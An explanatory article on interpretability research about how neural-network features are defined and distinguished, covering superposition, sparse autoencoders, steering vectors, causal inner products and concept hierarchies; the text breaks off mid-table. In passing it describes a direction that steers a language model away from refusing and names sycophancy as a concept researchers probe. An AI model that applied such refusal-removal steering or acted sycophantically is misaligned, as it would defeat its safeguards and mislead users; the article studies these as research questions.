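# How interpretability researchers tell a neural network's features apart by their position in its representational space

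## What a feature is, and how features are told apart

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights used in the arithmetic. Interpretability is the field that studies what those weights compute. Researchers in its mechanistic branch look inside the network for parts, called features, that correspond to recognisable things, such as a curve in an image or a day of the week in a sentence. They also study how features affect one another. Before anyone can say that two research groups have found the same feature, or that a feature stands for Tuesday and not for weekdays in general, they need an account of what a feature is and what distinguishes one feature from another.

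### Activations as points in a space

Each unit, or neuron, in a layer produces one number for a given input, called its activation. A layer of *d* units produces a list of *d* numbers, the vector *h*. This vector can be treated as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, in a space with one axis per unit, called the layer's activation space. Nobody can picture a space with several thousand axes, but lengths, angles and distances work the same way there as in three dimensions.

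In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept. The feature must also be causally linked to that concept, so that raising or lowering the activation changes the network's behaviour accordingly. They define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. They deliberately leave the geometry open. Researchers have proposed that features are single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, or curved surfaces (manifolds) along which a quantity such as the date varies.

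### From neurons to directions

The obvious place to look for a feature is in a single neuron, and this sometimes works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring one orientation. Another neuron in the same network, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. To test whether these share some subtle property, the researchers generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common between them.

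A neuron of this sort is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. This makes it a poor unit of analysis. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, and researchers can't consider them one at a time. Doubts about neurons also predate the curve detectors. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

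The next candidate for a feature is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Let φ be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The feature's strength in an activation *h* is the projection φᵀ*h*, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. In a layer of two neurons with φ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. The activation (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent even though both neurons' values are far from zero. A single neuron is the special case in which one coordinate of φ is 1 and the rest are 0.

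Whether it is worth looking for features in single units depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) show why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we apply an invertible linear map *M* to a set of word vectors, and *M*⁻¹ to the weights that read them, the network's outputs stay exactly the same even though every axis has changed. The original axes therefore had no special status. In other layers, an activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the axes special and makes features more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output) has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to search it for meaningful single units.

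The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. Another reason to expect linear representations is that a layer mostly takes weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a linearly represented feature in one step, while other formats would need more.

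Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. On the strong version directions are the best representation of every concept, and any activation is approximately a sum,

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where αᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on this input. The weak version says only that some concepts work like this. The evidence favours the weak one. Researchers have read many concepts off single directions and have changed models' behaviour by adding a direction to the activations, but they have also found representations that no single direction describes well. A success with one direction is itself easy to over-read. Researchers have found a direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing requests, and as Barez and colleagues point out, it does not follow that this direction is the whole of how the model represents refusal, or the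 only structure that would have worked.

### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*, for any fixed small tolerance. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also produces a small reading on the others.

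Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a network small enough to understand completely. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each the strength of one imaginary concept. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions *m* and then tries to recover it:

*h* = *Wx*,  *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*).

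ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column *Wᵢ* of the matrix *W* is the direction that the network assigns to concept *i*. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important concepts. Without the ReLU, the network represents only the *m* most important concepts. With it, the outcome depends on sparsity. Given five concepts and two dimensions, the trained network represents two concepts at right angles when all five are usually present. At 80% sparsity, it represents four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

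The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Suppose all five arrows have length 1 and only the first concept is present, at full strength. Projecting onto the five directions gives 1 for that concept, about 0.31 for each neighbour and about −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right concept, somewhat weakened. If the first and third concepts are both present at full strength, each gets a reading of about 0.19, while the second, which is absent, gets about 0.62. The network would then recover the wrong concept. Superposition is therefore useful when concepts rarely occur together.

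Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one, and how far it carries over to large models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

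### The sparse autoencoder

If a network does store features in superposition, someone who sees only the activations has to recover the list of directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths,

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*),

and the decoder adds up directions in those proportions,

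*ĥ* = *Dz* = *z*₁*D*₁ + *z*₂*D*₂ + ….

Each column *Dᵢ* is one dictionary element. The list is longer than the activation, usually by a whole-number factor, so a layer of 1,000 units might get a dictionary of 8,000 elements. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises inaccurate copies of the activation. The second penalises the use of many elements at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. This second penalty is usually based on the sum of the strengths, because the number of active elements, though the ideal measure, changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every column would halve the penalty without changing the copy, so designers fix the columns at length 1. The penalty still pushes strengths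 down even where an element clearly belongs. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths for each activation.

The method assumes that activations are sums of directions, which is close to the strong linear representation hypothesis, that only a few directions contribute to any one activation, and that there is a list of parts to find. Training produces a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold, so the dictionary's existence is not evidence for them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers would like to say the elements correspond to a unique set of concepts, but the training result supports only the claim that these directions reconstruct the training data sparsely. The elements also vary with the size of the dictionary and other training choices. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adds that researchers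 speak of a "complete" set of features without defining precisely what would make a set complete. A dictionary element therefore needs further evidence before it counts as a feature.

### Codes that split into parts and codes that do not

The assumption that there are parts to find is easier to examine with a small example. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) uses examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to show how biological neurons might represent coloured shapes. Each neuron is either on or off. There are four colours and four shapes, so there are sixteen possible objects.

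A local code gives every object its own neuron, so sixteen objects need sixteen neurons, and a red circle activates only the red-circle neuron. This is wasteful but flexible. The code can represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusion, and a later neuron can respond to any chosen set of objects.

A linear probe can also mislead researchers about the local code. The probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, would detect redness here perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects. Olah nevertheless thinks it is wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature, and he seems right. The probe shows that the colour can be worked out from the activations, but the code itself doesn't represent the red objects as similar to each other.

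Thorpe's second code has one neuron for each colour and each shape, eight in all, so a red circle activates the "red" and "circle" neurons. This code is distributed in one common sense of the word, because two neurons together represent one object. Since colour and shape have separate neurons, what the network learns about red carries over to red objects that weren't in its training data. But the code can be ambiguous when two objects are present. A red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a red square with a blue circle.

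Four neurons have sixteen on-off patterns, so they can represent sixteen objects if each object gets its own pattern. Thorpe calls this a highly distributed code. If the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, no neuron or direction stands for red. For example, let two neurons represent a red circle as (0, 0), a red square as (1, 1), a blue circle as (0, 1) and a blue square as (1, 0). The object is red exactly when the two neurons have the same value, but no threshold on a weighted sum of those values can separate the red objects from the blue ones. With weights *a* and *b*, the red objects score 0 and *a* + *b*, and the blue ones score *b* and *a*. Each pair of scores adds up to *a* + *b*, so the red scores cannot both be above a threshold while the blue scores are both below it.

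Researchers built the sparse autoencoder for the fourth code, the semi-distributed one. This code splits into parts, but each part is a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. Neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Neuron A also helps represent other colours, so its activity alone is not very informative, but the direction A + B is a feature.

Olah concludes that "distributed" has been used for two different things, composition and superposition, and that they compete for the same activation patterns. A group of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If *n* features can occur in every combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so at most *m* features fit. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so up to 2ᵐ fit. A network can mix composition and superposition when features rarely combine, because the unused combinations leave patterns free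 for other features.

A code splits into colour and shape if some part of the pattern stays the same when the colour stays the same and the shape changes. The number of neurons does not show whether a code splits this way. Two neurons for colour and two for shape would also cover sixteen objects with four neurons, and that code does split. A weighted sum of its two colour neurons, with a threshold, is enough to pick out any one colour. Elhage and colleagues call the general property decomposability, meaning that activations break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. They regard it as the most important property of a representation, ahead of linearity.

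### The pattern and what it stands for

So far "feature" has meant something inside the network, but the literature doesn't always use the word that way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction that philosophers of mind apply to brains, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal pattern that does the representing, and the content is what the pattern represents, usually something outside the system. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

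Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input (a content) and for the part of a network that represents it (a vehicle). *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the word for contents when it describes an ideal neuron that fires only in the presence of a feature "such as the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout". A few pages later, the word refers to a vehicle: curve detectors turn up reliably in capable vision models "and so are a feature". The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects these and similar passages, and finds the opposite drift in the work on InceptionV1, which mostly uses "feature" for something inside the network but occasionally uses it for what a neuron detects, such as eyes and whiskers. The toy network's notation is clearer than the prose around it, because *xᵢ* is the strength of a content and *Wᵢ* is the direction that is its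 vehicle.

One difficulty is that researchers have not settled which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, so a network that discovered an unknown regularity in protein folding would have no feature for it. The third, which they tentatively adopt, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Joshi and colleagues find no more agreement about the vehicle, meaning whatever in the network represents the property. They list neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits as things that researchers have called features.

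Using "feature" for the structure in activation space and "concept" for what it represents removes the ambiguity and makes a common kind of error easier to state. Researchers can identify a feature well enough to measure it and switch it on but still be wrong about which concept it represents, because they label it after looking at only some of the inputs that activate it. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes such an error with the label "coffee".

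### Two ways to say which feature it is

Philosophers have discussed several things that could make a feature represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list them: a pattern may get its content from the inputs that produce it, the behaviour it leads to, or its relations with other patterns in the same system. In practice, interpretability researchers tell features apart either by what activates each one, considered alone, or by where each one lies among a set of features.

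The study of InceptionV1's curve detectors identified neurons both by what excites them and by how they relate to one another. To study a single neuron, Olah and colleagues gathered the photographs that excite it most, generated images to excite it further, and drew artificial curves to see which ones it responded to. To compare neurons, they took the images that excite one detector and rotated them gradually. As that detector's activity faded, the detector for the next orientation took over, and together the detectors covered the full 360 degrees. Each detector can therefore be identified by its place in the circle.

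Suppose, for illustration, that a network places "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" along one line in activation space, at positions 0, 2, 3 and 6. A researcher using the first method collects the texts that bring the activation close to 3, finds that they describe mild afternoons and heated rooms, and names that position "warm" without referring to the other three words. A researcher using the second method describes "warm" as the word between "cool" and "hot", one unit from "cool" and three from "hot".

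Comparing the passages that features respond to and comparing their positions often give the same answer, but the two methods fail in different circumstances. Suppose that in some collection of text the hot days are exactly the summer days. A feature for heat and a feature for summer would then respond to the same passages, so a list of those passages could not tell them apart. Their neighbours might, because "hot" lies beyond "warm", while "summer" lies between "spring" and "autumn".

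Relative positions can also stay the same across networks. A second network might place the same four words at 20, 16, 14 and 8. The coordinates are all different and the order is reversed, but the gaps are 4, 2 and 6, twice the earlier gaps of 2, 1 and 3. Because the proportions are the same, a researcher who had lost the labels could restore them from the gaps alone. Joshi and colleagues connect this idea with structuralism, the philosophical view that science can give us knowledge of relations and invariants but not of things in themselves. Mathematicians similarly treat two structures as the same if a one-to-one matching preserves all the relations between their elements.

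This method also has weaknesses. If the four words were evenly spaced, their distances would be the same from either end, so someone would have to look at an input to learn which end was hot. Distances also depend on how each axis is scaled. The invertible map *M* that leaves a network's outputs unchanged may stretch one axis and not another, and in more than one dimension this can change which of two words is nearer to a third. Finally, a feature's relative position depends on which other features are in the set. If "cool" were removed, the point at 3 would still be active on the same texts, but it would now be identified as the only word between "cold" and "hot", exactly halfway.

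## Defining a feature by its contrast with alternatives

Researchers can look for a feature by comparing two alternatives that differ in only one concept and finding what changes in activation space. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in little besides the sex of the person, so the difference between a network's vectors for the two words may be the feature that represents sex. If it is, roughly the same difference should separate "man" from "woman".

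### Pairs that differ in one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the method a precise form. They work at the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The model turns the text so far, *x*, into a context vector λ(*x*). It also has a fixed output vector γ(*y*) for every word *y* in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which may be a piece of a word). A rule called softmax makes the probability of each word proportional to the exponential of a dot product:

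P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*)ᵀγ(*y*)).

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as a factor that can vary on its own, such as the sex of a person or the language of a word. It writes the concept of sex as male⇒female, and reversing the arrow reverses the vector that represents the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can take any value regardless of the other's value. Sex and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot become French and Russian at once.

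A concept has a linear representation among the output vectors if the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on are all positive multiples of one vector. Suppose that "king" lies at (1, 2), "queen" at (1, 5), "man" at (4, 1) and "woman" at (4, 3). The differences are (0, 3) and (0, 2). Their lengths differ, but both point along (0, 1), so (0, 1) is the direction for male⇒female. In a real model the differences only roughly agree, so the researchers average them over all *n* pairs:

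γ̃ = (1/*n*) × the sum of [γ(*y*ᵢ, female) − γ(*y*ᵢ, male)].

This direction determines how the model chooses between the members of a pair. If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the softmax denominators cancel, leaving

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(*x*)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If the difference between the two words' vectors points the same way in every pair, projecting the context vector onto that direction shows which side of the contrast the model favors for all the pairs. A linear probe also yields a direction, but it can pick up chance correlations in its training data. If the French texts were mostly about men, for example, the probe could associate French with maleness. Using pairs in which both words are in the same language avoids this problem.

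Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of word pairs, four were contrasts between languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms ("bad" and "terrible"). For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences between the words in the other pairs, and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed in that average direction. As a baseline, they did the same with the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The left-out differences aligned with the average much better than the random ones did for every concept except thing⇒part. Averaging still produced a vector for thing⇒part, as it does whether or not a concept has a direction.

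The quality of the word pairs limits how well this method works. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that "king" and "queen" differ as playing cards as well as in gender. Averaging across many pairs helps, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" don't have the card difference. A more serious limit is that many concepts, such as truthfulness and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), have no word pairs at all.

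### Differences between averages

For concepts of this kind, researchers compare whole texts. They might collect harmful requests and harmless ones, record the activation *h* that each produces at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean of *h* over harmful requests − mean of *h* over harmless requests.

The result is a difference-of-means vector, *v*. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. Any other difference between the sets remains, so if the harmful requests are also longer, *v* partly represents length. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of *v* to its activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

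Park and colleagues hold steering vectors to a stricter standard. Adding one should make the target concept more likely without changing the probability of any causally separable concept. A suitable pair of contexts would be "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", but they concede that pairs differing in only one respect are hard to find in practice.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, examine what the difference of means assumes. Computing *v* requires no notion of length or angle. Under a change of coordinates, *h′* = *Ah* + *t*, the shift *t* cancels in the subtraction and *v* becomes *Av*. Researchers make assumptions when they use the vector. Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied refusal, added their vector to activations at its full length, so its length affected the outcome. They also scaled it to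 length 1 and removed each activation's component along it, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues argue that the first intervention uses a displacement and the second a line, which are different objects, and that the combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment establishes.

Studies also differ in how they scale steering vectors. In Contrastive Activation Addition, researchers equalise the vectors' lengths across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer in later layers. In Activation Addition, another steering method, they leave the vectors as they are. The same steering strength, such as 2, can therefore change activations by different amounts in different papers.

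### Why angles need an inner product

Two vectors are parallel if one is a multiple of the other, and they stay parallel under any invertible linear map. Measured difference vectors, however, are at best nearly parallel. "Nearly parallel" and "orthogonal" describe angles, which depend on an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors. The usual choice is the dot product, but any rule of the form *uᵀMv* is equally valid mathematically if *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

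The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 1 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If we stretch the second axis threefold, the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the cosine falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32. If a unit in the next layer computes 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂, we can compensate for the stretch by dividing its second weight by three, so that it computes 2*h*₁ + *h*₂. It then gives 5 for (1, 3), as it did for (1, 1), and still gives 2 for (1, 0). The network does what it did before, but the angle between the vectors has grown from 45 degrees to about 72.

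The example also shows why a probe's weights differ in kind from a steering vector, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Stretching the activation from (1, 1) to (1, 3) shrank the probe's weights from (2, 3) to (2, 1), and the cosine between the weights and the activation fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting weights into displacements works in every coordinate system without an inner product. Researchers who compare probes with steering vectors by cosine have therefore chosen an inner product, often without saying so.

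How freely researchers can change coordinates depends on where in the network they take the vectors. After a ReLU, they can apply the stretch described above, because tripling the weights and bias that feed a unit triples its output, but they can't mix two units, because the ReLU acts on each one separately.

Attention heads allow much more freedom in how vectors are represented. A head computes how much to draw on an earlier word from the dot product of a query vector *q* and that word's key vector *k*. Multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix, and all the keys by its inverse transpose, leaves every score *qᵀk* unchanged, so the head's computation does not determine the angles between keys. Many models also rotate pairs of coordinates in *q* and *k* to encode a word's position in the text. Yao and colleagues show that this rotation reduces the freedom but still lets each pair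 of coordinates be scaled by its own factor, which is enough to change the cosines between keys.

This matters for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard the keys for different words. But the change to queries and keys does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

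*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured the effect in small trained networks. "Gauge freedom" is a physics term for changes in a description that leave everything observable unchanged. Cain inserted an invertible map after the hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and put its inverse into the final classifier. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average.

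Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, was 0.72. This corresponds to about eight shared neighbours out of ten, so Cain overstates the change in saying that roughly 28% of neighbours changed. A network trained on small photographs gave a similar overlap and a smaller average change in cosine, 0.05. The sizes of these effects depend on the map Cain chose, so they show what can happen but not how far off a typical published cosine is.

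### The causal inner product

The output layer's vectors can also be transformed without changing the model's predictions. Park and colleagues replace every output vector γ with *A*γ + β, and every context vector λ with *A*⁻ᵀλ, where *A* is any invertible matrix, *A*⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose and β is any constant vector. This changes every word's score in a given context by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. Training depends on the vectors only through the output probabilities, so it gives no obvious reason to prefer one inner product to another.

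They therefore use meaning to choose an inner product, requiring causally separable concepts to be orthogonal. They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, a causal inner product also converts the direction for a concept among the output words into the direction that changes the same concept when added to a context.

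Finding such an inner product directly would require reliable directions for a great many concepts. Park and colleagues take a shortcut through the vocabulary. If we draw a word at random from the list of words, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They assume that the same holds for any two separable concepts. (It need not hold for running text, where French passages might well be mostly about men.) It then follows, under some further conditions, that the covariance matrix of the output vectors, Cov(γ), restricts the choice of *M*. They use

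⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *uᵀ* Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*.

In effect, this rule shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary varies widely and stretches those in which it varies little, until the spread is equal in all directions. Statisticians call this whitening. The ordinary dot product of the whitened vectors equals the causal inner product of the originals.

Suppose the output vectors have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, and the directions for male⇒female and English⇒French are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and their cosine is 0.8, so they look closely related. The causal inner product divides each axis's term by the variance along that axis, which gives 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, so the two directions are orthogonal under it.

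The steering vector for male⇒female is Cov(γ)⁻¹(3, 1) = (1/3, 1). Adding it to a context vector raises the score along (3, 1) by 2 and leaves the score along (3, −1) unchanged. Adding (3, 1) itself would raise the score along (3, −1) by 8, making the model more likely to produce French.

The inverse covariance is one of many possible choices of inner product. In *d* dimensions, an inner product has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and the orthogonality of *d* concepts fixes only *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them, leaving *d* free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting the rest, and they take the simplest option.

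In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. Concepts about verbs overlapped with each other, as did the contrasts between languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every language contrast except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns.

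The steering vectors also worked. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the male⇒female vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five, behind "lady" and "woman". The vector did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

### Concepts without an opposite

Male⇒female has two natural values, so two words such as "king" and "queen" can differ in that feature alone. "Is an animal" has no natural opposite, and no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these cases by contrasting a category with the rest of the vocabulary.

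"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" starts with the set of words that have an attribute. One attribute is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal". Under the paper's stricter requirement for steering vectors, adding the vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds, or of dogs and cats. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and a narrower attribute such as "mammal".

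After whitening, *g*(*y*) denotes the output vector of word *y*, and *a* denotes the animal vector. Adding *a* to the context changes the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" by *aᵀ*(*g*("dog") − *g*("cat")). For a perfect animal vector, the requirement above makes this change zero, so "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with *a*, as do all other animal words. By the same argument, all non-animal words share a dot product with *a*, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The value shared by the animal words also gives the vector a natural length, whereas the earlier method gave only a direction.

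Now that the vectors have definite lengths, we can treat them as positions. In a two-dimensional whitened space, for example, mammal words might lie at (2, 0), bird words at (0, 2) and all other words at the origin. The vector for "mammal" is then (2, 0), the vector for "bird" is (0, 2), and the vector for "animal" is (1, 1), which has a dot product of 2 with every mammal word and bird word. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (1, −1), which is orthogonal to "animal" because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. The step from "mammal" to "bird", (−2, 2), is also orthogonal to "animal".

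When the researchers say that models encode hierarchy as orthogonality, they mean that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", which represents what distinguishes a mammal from animals in general. The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not themselves orthogonal (their cosine here is 0.71). Likewise, further down the hierarchy, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the vector from "mammal" to "dog".

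*Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* represents a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors for the alternatives. According to the paper's poster, this shape is a simplex as long as suitable contexts can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three alternatives or a tetrahedron for four.

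Adding a category such as "insect" to the set gives the shape a new corner without moving the old ones, because each corner comes from contrasting one category with all other words. But changing the vocabulary could move all the corners, because the covariance depends on every word.

To test the theory at scale, the researchers estimated vectors in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) reported results for Gemma-2B in their conference slides. They compared the number of steps between two concepts in WordNet with the cosine between the concepts' vectors, and found that the cosines reflected the hierarchy. They used shuffled vectors as the baseline, and also checked the predicted orthogonality across the whole hierarchy.

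### The same geometry from nonsense

Golechha and colleagues reran this analysis with the original code and settings, but with categories that should not have produced the same geometry. One set grouped emotions under joy, sadness, anger and so on. Another had five groups of unrelated words, such as "Random 1", which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense groups formed simplices and showed the same orthogonality as the animals. The animal categories still showed both patterns when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

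An example adapted from their argument, with only six words, *a* to *f*, and six dimensions, shows how this can happen. Whitening can make the six output vectors orthogonal, with each word on its own axis. We can call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and also call *a* a "lant". The vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) has the same dot product with each blegg and zero with each rube, as the theory requires of a vector for "blegg". The vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of "blegg" with the step from "blegg" to "lant" is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The hierarchy therefore satisfies the theorem, even though the categories are meaningless and the model need not have learned anything about them.

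Real vocabularies have far more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors orthogonal. It doesn't need to, because almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal already. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. Random points also form polytopes easily. Three random points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in a high-dimensional space a fourth random point will almost never fall inside it.

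The critics also object that the vectors for joy and sadness were orthogonal, when opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker because the theory predicts that result. The theory requires the vector for "sadness" to have a dot product of zero with every word outside the sadness category, including words for joy. The contrast between the two emotions is the difference between their vectors, and researchers could still steer in both directions along it.

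### Which results survive

The WordNet cosines need a stricter baseline than shuffling. In the six-word example, the cosine between "blegg" and "lant" is 0.58, while the cosine between "rube" and "lant" is zero. Cosines therefore reflect even a made-up hierarchy, because a category and its subcategory share words. If shuffling reassigns finished vectors to the wrong concepts, it removes both this overlap and the meaning, so it cannot show which of them produced the cosines. A nonsense hierarchy with the same nesting would be a fairer comparison.

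The evidence for parallel differences is stronger. Unrelated difference vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so parallel ones are unlikely to arise by chance. If the output vectors were random, we would have no reason to expect "queen" minus "king" to point along a direction computed from other pairs. The same reasoning supports the steering experiment, but the experiment adds less evidence than it appears to, because once the difference between "queen" and "king" aligns with the steering vector, the rise in the probability of "queen" relative to "king" follows from the softmax formula.

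Departures from orthogonality can also be informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to all 28 contrasts between eight European languages in three models. They accept that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, so they look at which pairs of contrasts are not orthogonal. These pairs followed known relationships between languages, which chance alone would not explain. They also report that the Germanic languages form a simplex. Closely related languages were nearer to each other within it, which is more informative than the simplex itself, since any four points in general position form a tetrahedron. Adding the vectors to steer the models changed the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the language of the generated text.

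*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives separate evidence that hierarchy shapes the vectors, and traces the pattern to how often words appear near one another in text. From those statistics, the researchers predicted that the leading principal components of a set of word vectors (the directions in which the set varies most) would separate the broadest groups in a branch of WordNet, and that later components would separate the finer groups. The prediction held for a simple word-vector model and extended to large language models. There is no reason to expect this order from arbitrary groups of words. The researchers conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but that it need not come from exactly orthogonal directions.

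Park and colleagues tested only single words at the output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves out relations involving names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and studies such relations in the intermediate layers.

### Choosing a metric

To deal with gauge freedom, Cain suggests that researchers either use only quantities that no change of coordinates affects or fix the coordinates by convention, for instance by whitening. Cain's whitening uses the covariance of a layer's activations, so it depends on which texts or images the researcher feeds in. Park and colleagues instead used the covariance of the output words.

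Yao and colleagues do not recommend a single metric. They ask researchers to say which changes of coordinates their claim survives, and they sort common measurements accordingly:

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Which points lie on a line; the dimensions of subspaces and of their intersections | Angles, lengths, nearest neighbours |
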